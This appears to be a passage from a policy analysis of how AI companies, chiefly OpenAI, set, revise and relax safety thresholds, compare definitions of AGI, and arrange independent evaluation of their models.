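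Companies often have good reasons to revise thresholds, which they write before they know what new models will be like. A test can become too easy or turn out to measure the wrong thing. The law can also change, which is one reason OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will keep updating the framework. A company that could never revise a threshold might have to keep useless safeguards or rely on a test that misses a new danger.

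Some revisions remove the thresholds for a risk altogether. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category with its own thresholds in its framework, because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that testing for the ability to spread disinformation and undermine democracy had become voluntary. OpenAI may have been right that persuasion needs other remedies, and it still bans the use of its products to manipulate political views. But after the change, no persuasion test result could put a model over a threshold in the framework.

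*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) gives a useful standard for revising rules. The rule should exist before the test, changes should be recorded, old results should remain understandable, and a new rule should apply only to later results. Suppose a model scores 60 when the cutoff is 50, and the company then raises the cutoff to 70. The company should still treat that model as over the threshold and apply the new cutoff starting with the next one. If it thinks the old cutoff was a mistake, it can say so and publish the result under both. Applying new rules only to later results makes most sense when the change loosens a rule, because a company that discovers a new danger shouldn't wait for the next model before it adds safeguards.

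### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has

OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Fortune reported criticism of this clause in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

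One reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model burden honest users and prevent little harm if attackers can already get the same help from an unprotected model. But the conditions permit a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of harmful requests and the rival's stop 20 per cent. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 25 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and that condition doesn't put a number on "meaningfully". OpenAI could make the promise much firmer by naming a minimum, such as 90 per cent, that would apply whatever its rivals did.

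OpenAI's promised halt at the Critical level has a similar weakness, because the 2025 framework did not set the standard that safeguards must meet for the halt to end. Unless OpenAI set that standard beforehand, it would have to do so during a halt, while losing time to competitors. A vague rule can still have some effect. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

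### Who writes, certifies and revises the definition?

Aguilera Briones developed DAF-AGI, a method for comparing definitions of AGI on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the result of a test, whether the definition requires broad ability, whether its position on autonomy is clear, whether it includes a precise standard of comparison, and whether its meaning stays stable. The criteria measure how useful a definition is for settling disputes, not whether it is true.

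| Definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

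Aguilera Briones then considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the first definition could support this claim. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare systems to a well-educated adult, but they require a system to match that person in all ten abilities. Someone who makes the claim can therefore rely on an easy definition and still benefit from the prestige of a demanding one.

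One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the scores, and nobody has independently repeated the scoring. Others might score some definitions differently. For example, OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which humans AI must outperform, so its "partial" for comparison could easily be "low". Some of the evidence is also out of date. Aguilera Briones cites a best score of 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8 per cent.

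The criteria are also meant for settling public claims about AGI. An early warning can reasonably give some false alarms, which would be a fault in a rule for declaring that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones therefore doesn't score companies' safety thresholds. A separate part of the method, an audit of who controls a definition, is more useful for them. Applied to OpenAI's 2025 framework, it gives these answers:

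| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who writes the thresholds? | OpenAI |
| Who has an interest in the result? | OpenAI, which can release a model sooner if it is below the threshold |
| Who certifies the result? | An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision |
| Who can check it? | Outside evaluators, when OpenAI thinks a release needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available |
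| Who can revise the thresholds? | OpenAI |

None of this shows that OpenAI's decisions are wrong. Its finding on Astra went against its commercial interest. But if it had decided that Astra was below the threshold, outsiders would have had few ways to challenge that decision.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The evaluations could give outsiders much better evidence, but OpenAI would still write and revise the thresholds.

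Publication will be difficult, because companies have legitimate secrets. OpenAI's framework allows it to redact or summarise results, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A company and its evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing, before they see the data, which results would put a model over the threshold. They would give that agreement to a third party. The evaluators could later publish it and say which result they found, without releasing the data. The public would still have to trust the evaluators' account, but the company could no longer decide what the results meant after seeing them.
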